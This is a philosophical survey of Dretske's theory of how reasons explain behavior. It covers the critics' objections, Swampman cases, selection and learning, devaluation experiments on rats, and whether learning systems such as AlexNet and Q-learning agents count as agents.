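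Dretske himself came to deny that reasons cause the behavior they explain. In *Mental Causation* (1999), he accepts that meaning depends on facts outside the brain and that causes work through intrinsic properties. He argues that these claims make meaning idle only if reasons also cause the behavior they explain. On one reading, his denial fits the process view of behavior quite well, although it sounds like a reversal. If the rat's behavior is C's causing M, then C is part of the behavior and can't also be its cause. C causes the movement of the paw, and facts about C explain why C causes that movement. Even on this reading, Ludwig can ask which facts about C these are, and the answer still seems to be facts about what C indicated.

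### Neural explanations of structure

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's essay *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* maintains that anyone who thinks minds are real needs some account of how mental events can cause things. Ludwig credits Kim with the general form of an objection to Dretske's account. Dretske had assigned triggering causes to biology and structuring causes to psychology, but biology can explain structure too. Each time food followed a press, for example, a chemical signal might have strengthened whichever synapses had just been active, including the ones that lead from C to the paw. That would be a structuring explanation that mentions neither beliefs nor lights.

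Pacherie (2015) defends Dretske by arguing that the two explanations answer different questions, one about when a movement occurs and the other about why it is a movement of this kind. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the nerve signals behind one press leave nothing to explain. It doesn't answer Kim, because facts about the synapses also explain why C causes presses rather than something else.

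A better reply is that the story about synapses is incomplete. It begins with food arriving just after C has occurred and the paw has moved, but it doesn't explain why food kept arriving at those moments. Food arrived then because the box gave food for presses in the light, and C occurred when the light was on. To explain this, a neuroscientist has to look outside the rat's skull and include the bulb and the food tray. That explanation will include the correlation between C and the light, though perhaps without calling it indication.

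The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* reports a dilemma that Kim raised for Dretske in 1989. If some behavior has a cause that is mental and not physical, then some physical events lack a sufficient physical cause, so the physical world is not closed. If the cause is physical, the exclusion problem returns. Indication seems to survive this dilemma. It is an ordinary natural relation, like the one between a tree's rings and the weather, so it doesn't threaten the closure of the physical world. Nor does it compete with the changes in the synapses, because it helped to bring them about. An electrician's work and the wires in the wall likewise don't compete to explain why the heater comes on. However, this defense of indication doesn't extend to meaning.

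Ludwig thinks that the distinction between triggering and structuring causes can't remove the competition, but that a more ordinary idea might. His computer doesn't sink through his desk because the desk is solid. One could also explain this by the electrostatic forces at the two surfaces. Nobody has to choose between these explanations, because the desk's microstructure explains its solidity. Reasons might depend on neurophysiology in a similar way, though Ludwig leaves open exactly what this dependence would be. The comparison is of limited help to Dretske, because the desk's microstructure is inside the desk, while much of what gives C its meaning lies in the rat's past.

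Baker's *Dretske on the explanatory role of belief* (1991) took up the same part of Dretske's theory, and in 1993 she drew a more radical conclusion about mental causation in general. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that nobody can solve the exclusion problem while accepting the usual principles about the physical world. Since people routinely and successfully explain behavior by beliefs, she concluded that the principles are wrong and that we should give up causal closure. Kim replied that this success is what needs explaining. Dretske can agree with Kim, since he never doubted that explanations by belief succeed and wrote *Explaining Behavior* to show how they could.

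### What learning is sensitive to

In *The structuring causes of behavior*, Hofmann and Schulte (2014) combine several of these criticisms in three steps and conclude that the real structuring causes of behavior are quite different from facts about meaning.

They first argue that if facts about meaning are to be structuring causes, Dretske has to distinguish meanings much more finely than anyone normally would. If one rat is trained to press a lever when the light is on and another is trained to pull a chain, we would naturally say that both believe the same thing, that the light is on. But for the meaning of C to explain why the first rat presses, it has to include the fact that C came to cause presses, not just some movement or other. The two rats then have beliefs with different meanings, and meaning defined this specifically no longer looks like meaning. Ludwig's complaint about the words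 "some bodily movement" concerns the opposite problem, that meaning defined so generally doesn't explain the particular behavior.

Hofmann and Schulte then argue that even these very fine meanings can't do the causing, because facts about information are better candidates. Information here is what Dretske calls indication, which on his account is an ingredient of meaning but distinct from it. Their argument agrees with Ludwig and fits the case of the two rats with weak connections, where indication was enough for learning and the function added nothing.

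Finally, they go beyond Ludwig and argue that the real structuring cause isn't information either, but facts of co-instantiation, which are facts about C and the light actually occurring together. The difference matters because Dretske's definition of indication excludes lucky matches. Suppose that C had no connection with the light but, by an extraordinary coincidence, occurred on exactly those trials when the light was on. C would indicate nothing, yet food would still have followed presses that came after C, and the connection between C and pressing would have grown just as strong.

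O'Brien reaches a similar result from Dretske's example of the thermostat, whose metal strip is supposed to get its job because of what it indicates. The temperature causes changes in the strip, and the strip's curvature also matches the temperature, degree by degree. O'Brien separates these two facts. A strip that matched the temperature by mere correlation would still run the furnace properly. A strip that got hotter with the room but kept its shape would be useless, even though the temperature would still cause changes in it. He concludes that the match explains how the thermostat controls the furnace. He then uses this conclusion to defend the view that inner states represent things by resembling them, a much larger claim than the example can support.

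In any real box, C occurs with the light because light reaches the rat's eye and the eye affects its brain. If the two had matched only by luck, they would almost certainly have stopped occurring together within a few trials. So indication explains why C and the light kept occurring together, and their occurring together explains why food strengthened the connection. Indication can therefore still be a cause, one step further back in the chain, but meaning has no comparable place there. Dretske would need to say that the rat learned because of what C indicated in roughly the sense that a house is warm because somebody wired the heater correctly.

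### One press of the lever

Other critics object that Dretske explained the wrong thing. According to Figdor (2003), in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, they wanted to know how the meaning of a mental state plays a causal role each time the state causes a movement, but Dretske explained why states of one type cause movements of another type. Lalor makes the same complaint and quotes Dretske's 1990 paper, where Dretske concedes that an otherwise identical event without the meaning would have had the same effects in similar circumstances. He hopes that meaning helps to explain the general pattern.

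The complaint is unfair in one respect, because a structuring cause does contribute to particular events. The electrician's work in June helped cause the heater to come on in January, and the rat's training helped cause the press it made a minute ago. The training did so by leaving a connection between C and the paw. Given that connection, C now moves the paw because of C's own physical properties. So the critics are right that, on Dretske's account, meaning plays no further part at the time of the act.

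Figdor thinks Dretske had the means to repair this. Dretske already held that a bodily movement is part of behavior but not identical with it. Figdor extends this treatment to mental states, so a belief would presumably involve a brain state without being identical with it. The belief, with its meaning, could then be a cause of the single movement, which is the kind of cause critics asked for. But the comparison with coins applies to this repair as well. A dollar coin is more than a piece of metal of a certain size, and it releases the can, but the machine responds only to the size. Someone who adopts the repair has to show that the belief moves the paw because of the part that goes beyond the brain state.

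Lalor responds by questioning what counts as the same effect. He imagines a man called Thrifty Theo who wants briquets for his grill. Theo couldn't say what briquets consist of, but he looks up a dealer in the phone book, and the dealer sells him the right thing. If people in Theo's town had used the word for something else, the same brain state might have led him to buy that instead. For Lalor, then, what a mental state can bring about depends partly on the phone book, the dealer and the way other people use words, so an identical brain in a different town would not have the same effects.

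This works well for shopping, where the result of an action depends heavily on the world outside the agent, but less well for the rat. A press is a small movement that follows C almost at once and needs no help from outside the rat. Whether the press brings food does depend on the box. But Dretske asked why the paw goes down when C occurs, and how we describe the results makes no difference to that question.

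### Whether the press is still an action

Suppose the critics are right that C came to control the paw because it reliably occurred with the light, and that C's meaning contributed nothing. Is the lever press still an action?

Butlin's three conditions don't mention meaning. They require only that C is correlated with a feature of the world and that the learning depends partly on this correlation. The timing argument doesn't cast doubt on either requirement. Most of what Hofmann and Schulte say doesn't either, because "correlated" is weaker than Dretske's strict notion of indication and closer to the facts that they think do the causing. So the conditions still distinguish the trained rat from the patient with the knee jerk and from an animal whose connections a surgeon strengthened.

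The critics do weaken the reason for calling the result action. Dretske thought of action as behavior that thought controls, which he took to require that a thought move the body because of what it means. If meaning only points to the past, the rat's belief explains its press in the way that sunburn explains red skin. One could decide that this is enough control. The rat presses in the light because doing so has brought it food, and nothing similar is true of the patient's knee. That difference is real, and it seems to capture much of what people mean when they say the rat did something for a reason.

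Someone who wants more from action than this could say that the rat never acts, and look for action only in creatures that can consider their reasons. Or they could accept that the rat is an agent but explain its agency by something other than its past. The training affects today's press only through the connection it left behind, and Ludwig thinks we could explain a person's behavior by reasons even if we knew that the person had existed for only five minutes. If that is right, the press may be an action because of how the rat is organized now.

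## The view that present organization matters, not learning history

Suppose two rats have brains that match cell for cell. One spent three weeks learning to press a lever when a light comes on, and the other came into being this morning by a freak accident. Both press the lever when the light comes on. On Dretske's account, the trained rat believes that the light is on and performs an action, while the new rat does neither.

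The rival view is that something is an agent because of how it works now. Its agency depends on which inner states it has, what those states respond to and how they combine to produce movement. Rats usually come to be organized this way through training, but a rat organized the same way without training would be just as much an agent. Similarly, a key that fits your front door opens it whether a locksmith cut it or a factory produced the right shape by luck.

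There are good reasons for this view. Past training affects the rat's press today only through its lasting effects, so the rat's present state and surroundings are enough to predict what it will do next. People also recognize agents without asking about their pasts. If a stray dog pushes at a gate, tries the latch with its nose and then looks for a gap in the fence, you can tell that it wants to get through. It doesn't seem to matter how, or even whether, it learned about gates.

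Philosophers disagree in a similar way about what determines a person's reasons. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, gives the example of Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer up Sarah. She might like lilies, or she might appreciate any gift of flowers, and either fact would justify buying them. Those Butterfill calls Mentalists, including Davidson, hold that Ashwin's state of mind determines which fact is his reason, while those he calls Teleologists, including Ruth Millikan, hold that the function of the action does. On Millikan's version, Ashwin buys lilies because earlier purchases of this kind cheered people up, and his reason is whatever explains why those purchases succeeded.

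Dretske belongs partly in both camps, because he explains the press by what the rat believes but holds that its past determines what it believes. Another Teleologist, Rowland Stout, appeals to what an action is suited to bring about, rather than to what similar actions brought about in the past. So someone can hold that functions explain behavior without holding that history matters. Butterfill concludes that there are two kinds of purposive action and that neither model fits both. Someone who sprints for the last bus has a purpose, but may not know whether it is to reach the door in time or to catch the driver's eye.

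### Learning, evolution and design

Dennett (1991) made a more specific challenge to Dretske in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*. According to Butlin, Dennett argued that evolution or design could also fit a creature's inner states and behavior to its surroundings, so it is unclear why learning has to do it.

A newly hatched sea turtle crawls toward the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea. Some inner state of the turtle indicates where the light is. That kind of state presumably came to control crawling in the turtle's ancestors because hatchlings that followed the light tended to reach the water. If we replace "learning" with "evolution" in Dretske's conditions for action, the turtle seems to meet them. Its inner state also seems capable of error, since hatchlings near a brightly lit hotel may crawl inland.

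The quick reply is that thermostats and plants would count as agents without the learning requirement. Butlin calls this reply unsatisfying. It shows that agency requires more than a useful link between an inner state and an output, but the further requirement might be something other than learning, such as a more complex organization.

Butlin finds some further support for Dretske in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence. They call a system autonomous if it has some independence from its designers' knowledge. More generally, an autonomous system doesn't rely entirely on the information that shaped it at the start. The turtle crawling toward the hotel relies on what worked for its ancestors, whereas a rat will eventually stop pressing if pressing stops bringing food.

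That difference is plausibly important, but it concerns what the two animals can do now. A rat that came into being this morning could also learn from its failures. So the appeal to autonomy supports requiring that agents be able to learn, but Dretske also requires that the behavior itself resulted from learning. Butlin says that fully justifying the learning requirement would take more argument, and he grants the requirement to Dretske in order to discuss something else.

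### Whether selection explains one animal's wiring

Dretske had a more principled reason for leaving evolution out. He held that natural selection explains why organisms wired in a certain way exist, but not why any particular organism is wired that way.

Suppose a choir admits only people who can read music. This rule explains why everyone in the choir reads music, but not why Maria, one of the altos, does. She reads music because her grandmother taught her. Without the rule, the choir would have had some different members, but Maria would still read music. If natural selection is like the admission rule, it determines which turtles there are, without making any of them the way it is. Learning is more like the grandmother's teaching, because it changes an individual who already exists.

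If this is right, the structuring causes of a turtle's crawling are its genes and development, not the success of its ancestors. Neither its genes nor its development depended on what the turtle's own inner states indicated.

The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the most influential argument for this claim about selection, and Birch (2012) reconstructs it in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*. Selection explains why an organism's ancestors survived, and therefore why the organism exists, but that isn't enough to explain its traits. For example, your ancestors may have benefited from having an appendix, and this may be part of why you exist, but it doesn't explain why you have an opposable thumb. Sober compares this to a man whose sweet tooth explains why he orders dessert, but not why he gets cake rather than ice cream.

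Sober then imagines organisms that each have only one parent, in a population where selection favors a trait G over a trait B. One organism with G has two offspring, which both inherit G, while another organism has none. Selection explains this difference in the number of offspring. If selection had favored B instead, the parent with G would have had either no offspring or offspring that still had G. Either way, neither of the actual offspring would have had B. Sober concludes that selection doesn't explain why the offspring have G rather than B.

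The argument assumes that these offspring could not have had a different parent, which is a strange thing for the agency of turtles to depend on. Joel Pust pointed out this assumption, and much of the later dispute has been about whether it is true.

Karen Neander defended the opposite view by pointing out that selection is cumulative. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* illustrates this with a species whose members all carry the gene sequence A2, B2, C2, which evolved by successive mutations from A1, B1, C1. Once selection had made A2 common, there were many more organisms in which a mutation to B2 would produce the combination A2, B2. Selection therefore helped to create the later sequence as well as to spread it. The paper rejects Neander's conclusion on the ground that mutation causes the changes and selection only makes them persist. Sober could also reply that each organism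 still got its sequence from its parent.

Birch finds a different weakness in Sober's argument. Sober assumes that selection explains why an organism has G rather than B only if it would have had B under the opposite selection. Suppose that a traveler can't get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Either obstacle alone would have stopped the traveler, so Sober's standard wrongly implies that neither helps to explain why the traveler is stuck.

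In a similar case from biology, a moth is dark because its parents carried the gene for dark coloring. But selection against pale moths could be so strong that pale parents would have died too young to breed. In that case, if this moth's parents had carried the gene for pale coloring, the moth would not have existed, so it would not have been pale. Sober's standard then implies that the parents' genes don't help to explain the moth's color.

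Birch prefers a test from the philosopher Michael Strevens. You construct the most plausible story in which the alternative happened, and see which actual events you had to remove. For the traveler, you have to remove both the leaves and the strike, so both are relevant. For the bat to have feathers instead of fur, there would have to be many mutations and also different selection, because a bat partway to feathers would probably have done badly and left no descendants. Selection therefore helps explain why this particular bat has fur rather than feathers.

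On this test, the verdict on the turtle depends on which alternative we consider. If we ask why it crawls toward the light rather than lying still, the most plausible scenario in which it doesn't move involves an injury or a single harmful mutation, with no change in past selection. If we ask why light guides it rather than, say, an elaborate sense of smell, the alternative would probably require different selection. Dretske wanted to know why C causes M "rather than something else", which leaves the alternative open. His reason for excluding evolution therefore holds for only some questions about behavior, which makes it a shaky basis for a general distinction between agents and everything else.

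It also doesn't exclude design, because what an electrician did explains why this particular thermostat turns on the heater. Dretske needs a separate reason to exclude design, and the obvious one is that what the strip indicates made a difference only because the electrician knew about it.

### A plant that lightens its flowers

The scarlet gilia is a better test than a thermostat because nobody designed it and it benefits from changing color. Paige and Whitham, in *Individual and population shifts in flower color by scarlet gilia*, found that the flowers shift from darker to lighter colors during the flowering season, as the hummingbirds that pollinate the plant leave. The remaining pollinator, a hawkmoth, prefers lighter flowers, and plants that shift reproduce more successfully than plants that don't.

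The parallel with the rat is fairly close. The condition in the world (F) is that the season is late and the hummingbirds are leaving. Some inner state of the plant (C) presumably correlates with the lateness of the season. The output (M) is the lightening of the flowers, and the result (R) is pollination by hawkmoths. Selection seems to have preserved the link between C and M because C occurs when lightening benefits the plant.

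Paige and Whitham compared plants that lightened with others that did not, so a plant can evidently stay dark without any change in what selection favors. On Strevens's test, the history of selection therefore doesn't help explain why a particular plant lightened rather than staying dark. Dretske's exclusion of evolution looks right for that question.

However, someone who cares only about present organization can exclude the plant more simply. As far as anyone knows, the gilia has no state that registers whether its new color is attracting moths, and it has no alternative to try if the color fails. It is much more like the thermostat than the stray dog at the gate. Both views therefore exclude the plant, which is the natural verdict, so it doesn't help to choose between them. A more useful case would be something with the organization of a dog or a person but no learning history.

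### States that are destined to mean something

A machine could be such a case. In 1993 Dretske denied that intelligence could be artificial, applying to machines the same learning requirement he applied to plants. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* replies that engineers could install states "destined" to acquire meanings, which would allow "a tempered version of the classical dream in AI".

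An engineer might give a warehouse robot an internal state that occurs when its battery runs low, and connect that state to a routine that drives the robot to its charger. She might also build the robot to drop any routine that keeps failing. On Dretske's account, the robot doesn't yet believe that its battery is low when it first drives to the charger, because the engineer made the connection. After two weeks of successful charging, the connection persists partly because of what the state indicates, and one could argue that the state now represents a low battery. Rupert's point that reinforcement can maintain an innate link suggests that Dretske might accept this.

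The engineer could have known in advance the date on which the robot would become an agent. This means Dretske's view allows for machine agency more readily than his 1993 claim suggests, but it also shows how little that change requires. If every trip to the charger succeeded, the robot's wiring need not have changed between the first evening and the end of the second week. Someone who thinks that agency depends on present organization will say that the robot was an agent at both times or at neither.

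### The five-minute person and the Swampman

Ludwig thinks his example of a person who has existed for only five minutes is clearest if you imagine being that person. Suppose you discovered that you came into being at noon and reached for a glass of water at 12:03. You would still say you did it because you were thirsty. On Dretske's view you would be wrong, because no history of learning led to the movement. Ludwig thinks this alone would justify rejecting the claim that ordinary explanations of action cite structuring causes, though he prefers to rely on other arguments.

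The best-known version of the case is Davidson's 1987 story of the Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a creature physically identical to a human being. The Swampman walks, talks and laughs when someone tickles him, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Davidson accepted that the Swampman would have no thoughts. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, reviews the dispute between those who find this unbelievable and philosophers who, like Dretske, tie meaning to history.

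Several of these philosophers accept the surprising verdict. Millikan and David Papineau say they are trying to find out what representation is, not to analyze everyone's concept of it, so an intuition about an imaginary creature can't refute them. Lalor explains why the intuition is so strong. In ordinary life, anything that looks, walks and quacks like a duck is a duck. This rule works because anything else is very unlikely to do all three, but in the story the unlikely thing has happened.

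Their best argument is about error. If lightning created a replica of a man during his heart attack, the replica would clutch its chest too. Something is wrong with the man, because his heart is supposed to pump blood and is failing to. Lalor denies that anything is wrong with the replica in this sense, because nothing in its past gave the object in its chest a function. Its past also doesn't determine what its brain states are supposed to indicate, so those states can't be wrong, and a state that can't be wrong can't be a belief. Neander calls them "replica-beliefs" instead, and she and Millikan think that without an evolutionary history the Swampman could not even begin to learn in the full sense.

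This argument is stronger for hearts than for thirst. A defender of present organization can say that the replica's present desire for water sets the standard by which its reaching succeeds or fails. An opponent will answer that the replica has only a replica of a desire. Neither side seems able to persuade the other at this point.

Lalor takes a middle position, agreeing that meaning needs some causal history but arguing that very little is enough. His Swampman appears while raising a hand to shoo a fly. He will soon stop if there is no fly, but if there is one, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving because his movements are coordinated with it. Lalor claims that the Swampman's inner states are about the fly by then, even if they weren't an instant earlier. By contrast, if something moved the Swampman to a different planet every instant, each with its own species of fly, his states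 would be about none of these flies, because he would have no settled connection with any one place.

If something like this is right, Ludwig's five-minute person has had plenty of time to start thinking. Dretske could say something similar about the rat that appeared this morning. It would not be acting at its first press, but once a few presses had brought food, the link between C and the movement of its paw would persist partly because of what C indicates. This makes the surprising verdict much easier to accept. But the verdict still applies to the first press, which might be exactly like the tenth, and Dretske would have to explain why only the tenth is an action.

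### Pressing for food that the rat no longer wants

Experimenters can't study a swamp rat, but they can compare ordinary rats that all learned to press for food and test what controls their pressing now. They do this by devaluing the food. *Lecture 02* (Butterfill, 2022), a set of course notes on the philosophy of behavioral science, describes two ways to do so, which are letting the animal eat its fill and making it associate the food with something unpleasant, such as a mild illness.

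In the version that uses illness, the experiment has three stages:

1. Rats learn to press a lever for a particular food.
2. Away from the lever, they eat the same food and then become ill.
3. They return to the lever, and the experimenter counts their presses while giving them no food.

Withholding food during the test matters because otherwise the rats could learn at that point that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without food, a rat has a reason to press less only if it combines two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

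Psychologists use the test to separate two kinds of process. A goal-directed process involves representing that the action causes the outcome and what the outcome is currently worth. A habitual process involves neither representation. Reward has strengthened a connection between the stimuli present and the movement, so the stimuli later produce the movement. Devaluation should stop the pressing if only a goal-directed process controls it, and should make no difference if only a habit does.

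In a classic study published in 1982, Christopher Adams rewarded some rats with food for each of 100 lever presses and others for each of 500. He then devalued the food for some rats in each group by pairing it with illness. These rats pressed less than rats whose food was still good if they had been trained with 100 rewarded presses, but about as much if they had been trained with 500. Long training seemed to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

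Other laboratories have found this result in rats, but it depends on the details of training. Kosaki and Dickinson reported in 2010 that rats given a choice between two actions with different rewards stayed sensitive to devaluation even after long training. The effect is less well established in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009, but in 2018 de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to produce such habits. So the number of rewarded presses doesn't reliably indicate whether behavior has become habitual. The distinction between the two processes doesn't depend on that number, because researchers can run the devaluation test on any animal, whatever its training.

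The two processes can also operate together. In an experiment that Anthony Dickinson described in 1985, rats pressed less after devaluation but did not stop. Butterfill treats this as a small puzzle, since devaluation should not have weakened a pure habit and should have eliminated a purely goal-directed action. The solution is that both processes influenced the same presses.

All of these rats learned to press in a way that meets Dretske's conditions for action, but only some of them act on what the food is worth to them now. Dretske's conditions don't distinguish these rats from the others. He describes learning as a process in which food strengthens a link between C and M. This is almost exactly how the psychologists describe a habit, and nothing in his description requires goal-directed control.

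Dretske's account of desire also has a problem with this case. If the rat's desire for food is its readiness to be changed by food, the illness has presumably removed the desire, since the food would no longer strengthen anything. If the rat still presses out of habit, Dretske can say that it presses because it wanted the food during training. That correctly explains how the habit arose, but it is an odd meaning for "it pressed because it wanted food".

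This shows that present organization matters to something people care about when they call an animal an agent, whether or not it is what makes behavior action. You can predict whether a rat that learned to press for food will stop once the food makes it ill if you know which process controls its paw, but not if you know only that it learned. A replica of a goal-directed rat would presumably stop, as the original would, although the replica had learned nothing.

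But behavior can be action without being goal-directed. Butterfill cites a cinema study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate more than people with a weak one, even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it. It would be strange to say that eating the popcorn merely happened to them. He suggests that a movement could count as an action if it is related in the right way to either a goal-directed or a habitual process. Someone who thinks agency depends on present organization can accept this, but then has to explain why a habit counts and a knee jerk doesn't. The natural answer is that the person learned the habit, which is Dretske's answer, or at least that the habit would eventually change if its results did.

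### Agency relative to a frame

The argument so far has assumed that there is a fact about whether a given rat, plant or machine is an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), who work on reinforcement learning, deny this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing a frame of reference, much as measuring speed does.

They start from four conditions for agency, which they take largely from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has goals, and it adapts what it does to what it senses in pursuit of those goals. Abel and colleagues argue that each condition depends on a choice:

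- The boundary around a person who is holding a stick could include the stick or leave it out.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables one puts into the causal model.
- Any system can seem to have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.
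- A policy that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, and fixed if only a change in the policy itself counts.

The last of these choices matters for the rats and for trained networks whose weights no longer change. An overtrained rat adapts its pressing to the light but not to the value of the food. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that what a system is adaptive to matters, rather than whether it is adaptive, and the devaluation test can show what the rat's pressing is adaptive to. People who disagree about whether the overtrained rat is really an agent can still agree on how often it will press.

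Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of a frame arbitrary, but their examples don't support this. People can draw the boundary around a person in several ways, and some of these explain much more than others. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one might choose between frames by how well they predict and explain, though they leave open which principles for choosing are defensible.

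History is one such principle, and the condition it meets best is the one that present organization has the most difficulty meeting. The thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be broken or doing its job. Its present workings don't determine which, but what its maker built it to do would. For a rat, which nobody built, the corresponding fact might be what its past presses have brought it.

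## The view that only learning from consequences produces action

If a rat's press is an action partly because of the results of its past presses, the kind of learning involved should matter. Dretske's conditions require learning but don't distinguish between kinds of learning, so Butlin thinks they count too much behavior as action. He agrees with Dretske that agency depends on history, but argues that the system must have learned from the consequences of its outputs, including consequences that came some steps later. His main counterexample is a computer program that labels photographs.

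### A picture classifier that meets Dretske's conditions

AlexNet, which Krizhevsky and colleagues described in 2012, is an artificial neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Training repeats four steps:

1. The network receives an image and assigns a probability to each category.
2. The training program supplies the correct label.
3. An algorithm works out how each connection in the network contributed to the error and changes the connections slightly to reduce it.
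4. The next image arrives.

Suppose that, partway through training, a certain pattern of activity occurs in AlexNet when the image shows a panda. Using the same letters as for the rat, call the pattern C, the panda in the image F, and the output that gives "panda" a high probability M. C correlates with F, so AlexNet meets the first condition. Over many images the network learns to produce M when C occurs, which meets the second. It also learns this because C correlates with F. Training tends to preserve connections from C to "panda" because they reduce the error, and they reduce it only because "panda" is usually the right label when C occurs. If C had occurred for teapots instead, the same procedure would have connected it to "teapot".

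AlexNet therefore seems to meet all three conditions, at least if its inner states work roughly this way. Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak. AlexNet performs the function of classifying images, but a heart also performs a function and isn't an agent, and nothing AlexNet does looks like the pursuit of a goal.

Dretske could accept the result. He already credits a rat with a thin belief about a light, so he might not mind crediting a classifier with a thin belief about pandas. The feeling that AlexNet isn't an agent is a weak argument by itself.

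A better reply comes from Dretske's account of desire, which Butlin's three conditions leave out. As Ludwig reports it, a desire for R is a tendency for a link to form when M results in R. The rat got food because it pressed, whereas AlexNet receives the correct label whatever it outputs. This reply isn't decisive, since one could insist that a small error results from a good output and has the same role as the food. But the classifier's history does seem to lack any effect of its outputs on the world.

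### Correct answers and rewards

AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the system receives the correct output for each input. The training set consists of pairs (x1, y1), (x2, y2) and so on. An unknown function f produces each y from its x, and the task is to approximate f. For AlexNet, f maps each image to its correct label. The pairs are independent of one another and of anything the network does, so if it mislabels a panda as a teapot, that doesn't change which image comes next.

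Reinforcement learning differs on both points. After each output, the system receives a new input, called a state, and a reward, which is a number that can be positive, negative or zero. The reward measures how well that step went but doesn't specify a better output. The new state depends on the previous state and the system's output. The aim is to find a policy, a mapping from states to outputs, that maximizes total reward.

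This can leave a learner with very little information. Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism* that the basic signal in chess is a win or a loss after a long series of moves, and nothing marks which of them were good. A good move may also bring no immediate gain. A player who gives up a knight to open a line to the enemy king loses material but may win the game because of it. The move has instrumental value, which is its worth as a means to later success.

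Butlin builds his definition on this idea. Something is an agent if and only if:

1. At least some of its outputs depend on its inputs, and it came to respond in this way through a process that involves learning.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about which inputs follow which outputs influences the process, and the process functions to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction, such as complete games.

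Butlin requires a system's learning to respond to the instrumental value of its outputs. This excludes a robot whose programmer has written in the shortest route through a maze, because it makes each turn for the sake of later ones but never learned to. It also excludes AlexNet, which has learned its outputs but produces none of them as a means to anything, and a network that merely learns to copy the outputs of a reward-trained system.

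### How an output gets credit for what comes later

Q-learning is a standard method of reinforcement learning, and it shows how learning can respond to something that hasn't happened yet when the output occurs. For each state s and each output a that is possible there, the system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect from producing a in s and choosing well afterwards. (Researchers call a an "action", but this is only the field's word for an output.) After each step the system calculates an error:

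R + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, and s' is the state it has just reached. Q(s', a') is its estimate for the best output available in that state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. If the error is positive, the step turned out better than the old estimate implied, and the system raises that estimate. A learning rate determines how far the estimate moves, so with a rate of 0.5 it moves by half the error.

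Suppose that a system starts in state s1, where it can produce output a2 or a3. Output a3 gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Output a2 gives no reward but leads to state s2, where a4 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all the estimates start at 0. The system sometimes produces outputs at random, since otherwise it might never learn what they lead to.

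On its first pass through a2 and a4, the system gets no reward for a2 and reaches a state whose highest estimate is still 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so Q(s1, a2) doesn't change. The system then gets a reward of 10 for a4, so the error is 10 and Q(s2, a4) rises to 5.

On the second pass, a2 again yields no reward, but the state it leads to now has an estimate of 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and Q(s1, a2) rises to 2.25. This is above 2, the highest the estimate for a3 can reach. From then on, a system that selects the output with the highest estimate will produce a2 in s1.

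| After pass | Q(s2, a4) | Q(s1, a2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 |
| many | close to 10 | close to 9 |

The system learned output a2 for its instrumental value, which means that the estimate for a2 rose only because a2 led to a state from which the system could get a reward of 10. Output a2 never produced a reward itself. If γ were 0, the middle term of the formula would vanish, Q(s1, a2) would stay at 0 however often the reward of 10 followed, and the system would settle on a3.

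In Dretske's terms, arriving in s1 is the triggering cause of a2. The structuring cause is the training, in which a2 led to s2 and s2 led to reward. To explain why s1 triggers a2 rather than a3, you have to mention what a2 led to, whereas you can explain why AlexNet labels an image "panda" without mentioning anything the label led to.

The best-known historical example is DQN (Deep Q-Network), which Mnih and colleagues described in 2015. It combined Q-learning with a deep neural network and played Atari video games at a human level. Its inputs were the screen pixels, its outputs were the moves open to a human player, such as pressing the joystick button, and its reward was the game score. The engineers trained it on each game separately, and learning a new game destroyed its ability to play the old one. DQN never received the true value of a move, only the immediate change in the score, which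 might be zero for a move needed to reach the highest scores.

At the moment of choice, DQN and AlexNet are rather alike. Both turn an array of pixels into a set of numbers, and neither does much reasoning about which output to produce. Butlin uses this against accounts that base agency on what happens just before an output, because it is hard to distinguish the two networks on that basis. Someone who considers only present organization could answer that DQN's numbers are estimates of future score and AlexNet's are probabilities of labels. But it is hard to explain why a number inside a network is an estimate of future score without mentioning how the network came to produce it or how more play would change it.

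A different worry is that the two kinds of learning aren't so distinct. Rothschild argues that supervised learning is at the core of most modern AI, including systems that learn from reward. A Q-learning update moves an estimate toward a target, much as AlexNet's training moves an output toward a label. The system in the worked case just made its own target, 4.5, from its estimate for s2.

This seems right, and it means that we can't tell from the name of a training method whether something is an agent. But Butlin only needs a distinction between kinds of feedback, which holds even if one algorithm can process both. The target was 4.5 because a2 had led to s2, whereas the label on a photograph contains no information about what the network's output led to.

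### Slot machines, planners and models of the world

Butlin applies the definition to several other systems, including programs that solve "multi-armed bandit" problems. In these problems, named after slot machines, a system can pull any of several levers, each of which pays varying amounts, and has to find out which pays best. The programs learn from reward, but Butlin says they aren't generally agents. The situation is the same after every pull, so a program can do well without exploiting any effect of its outputs on its later inputs.

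Planners fail for the opposite reason, because they take full account of instrumental value but have learned nothing. The programmer gives a planner a model of its environment, including where each output leads and what reward it brings. In the worked case, the planner would calculate that a2 followed by a4 yields 10 and would choose a2 on its first try. Butlin thinks such systems have too little autonomy to be agents.

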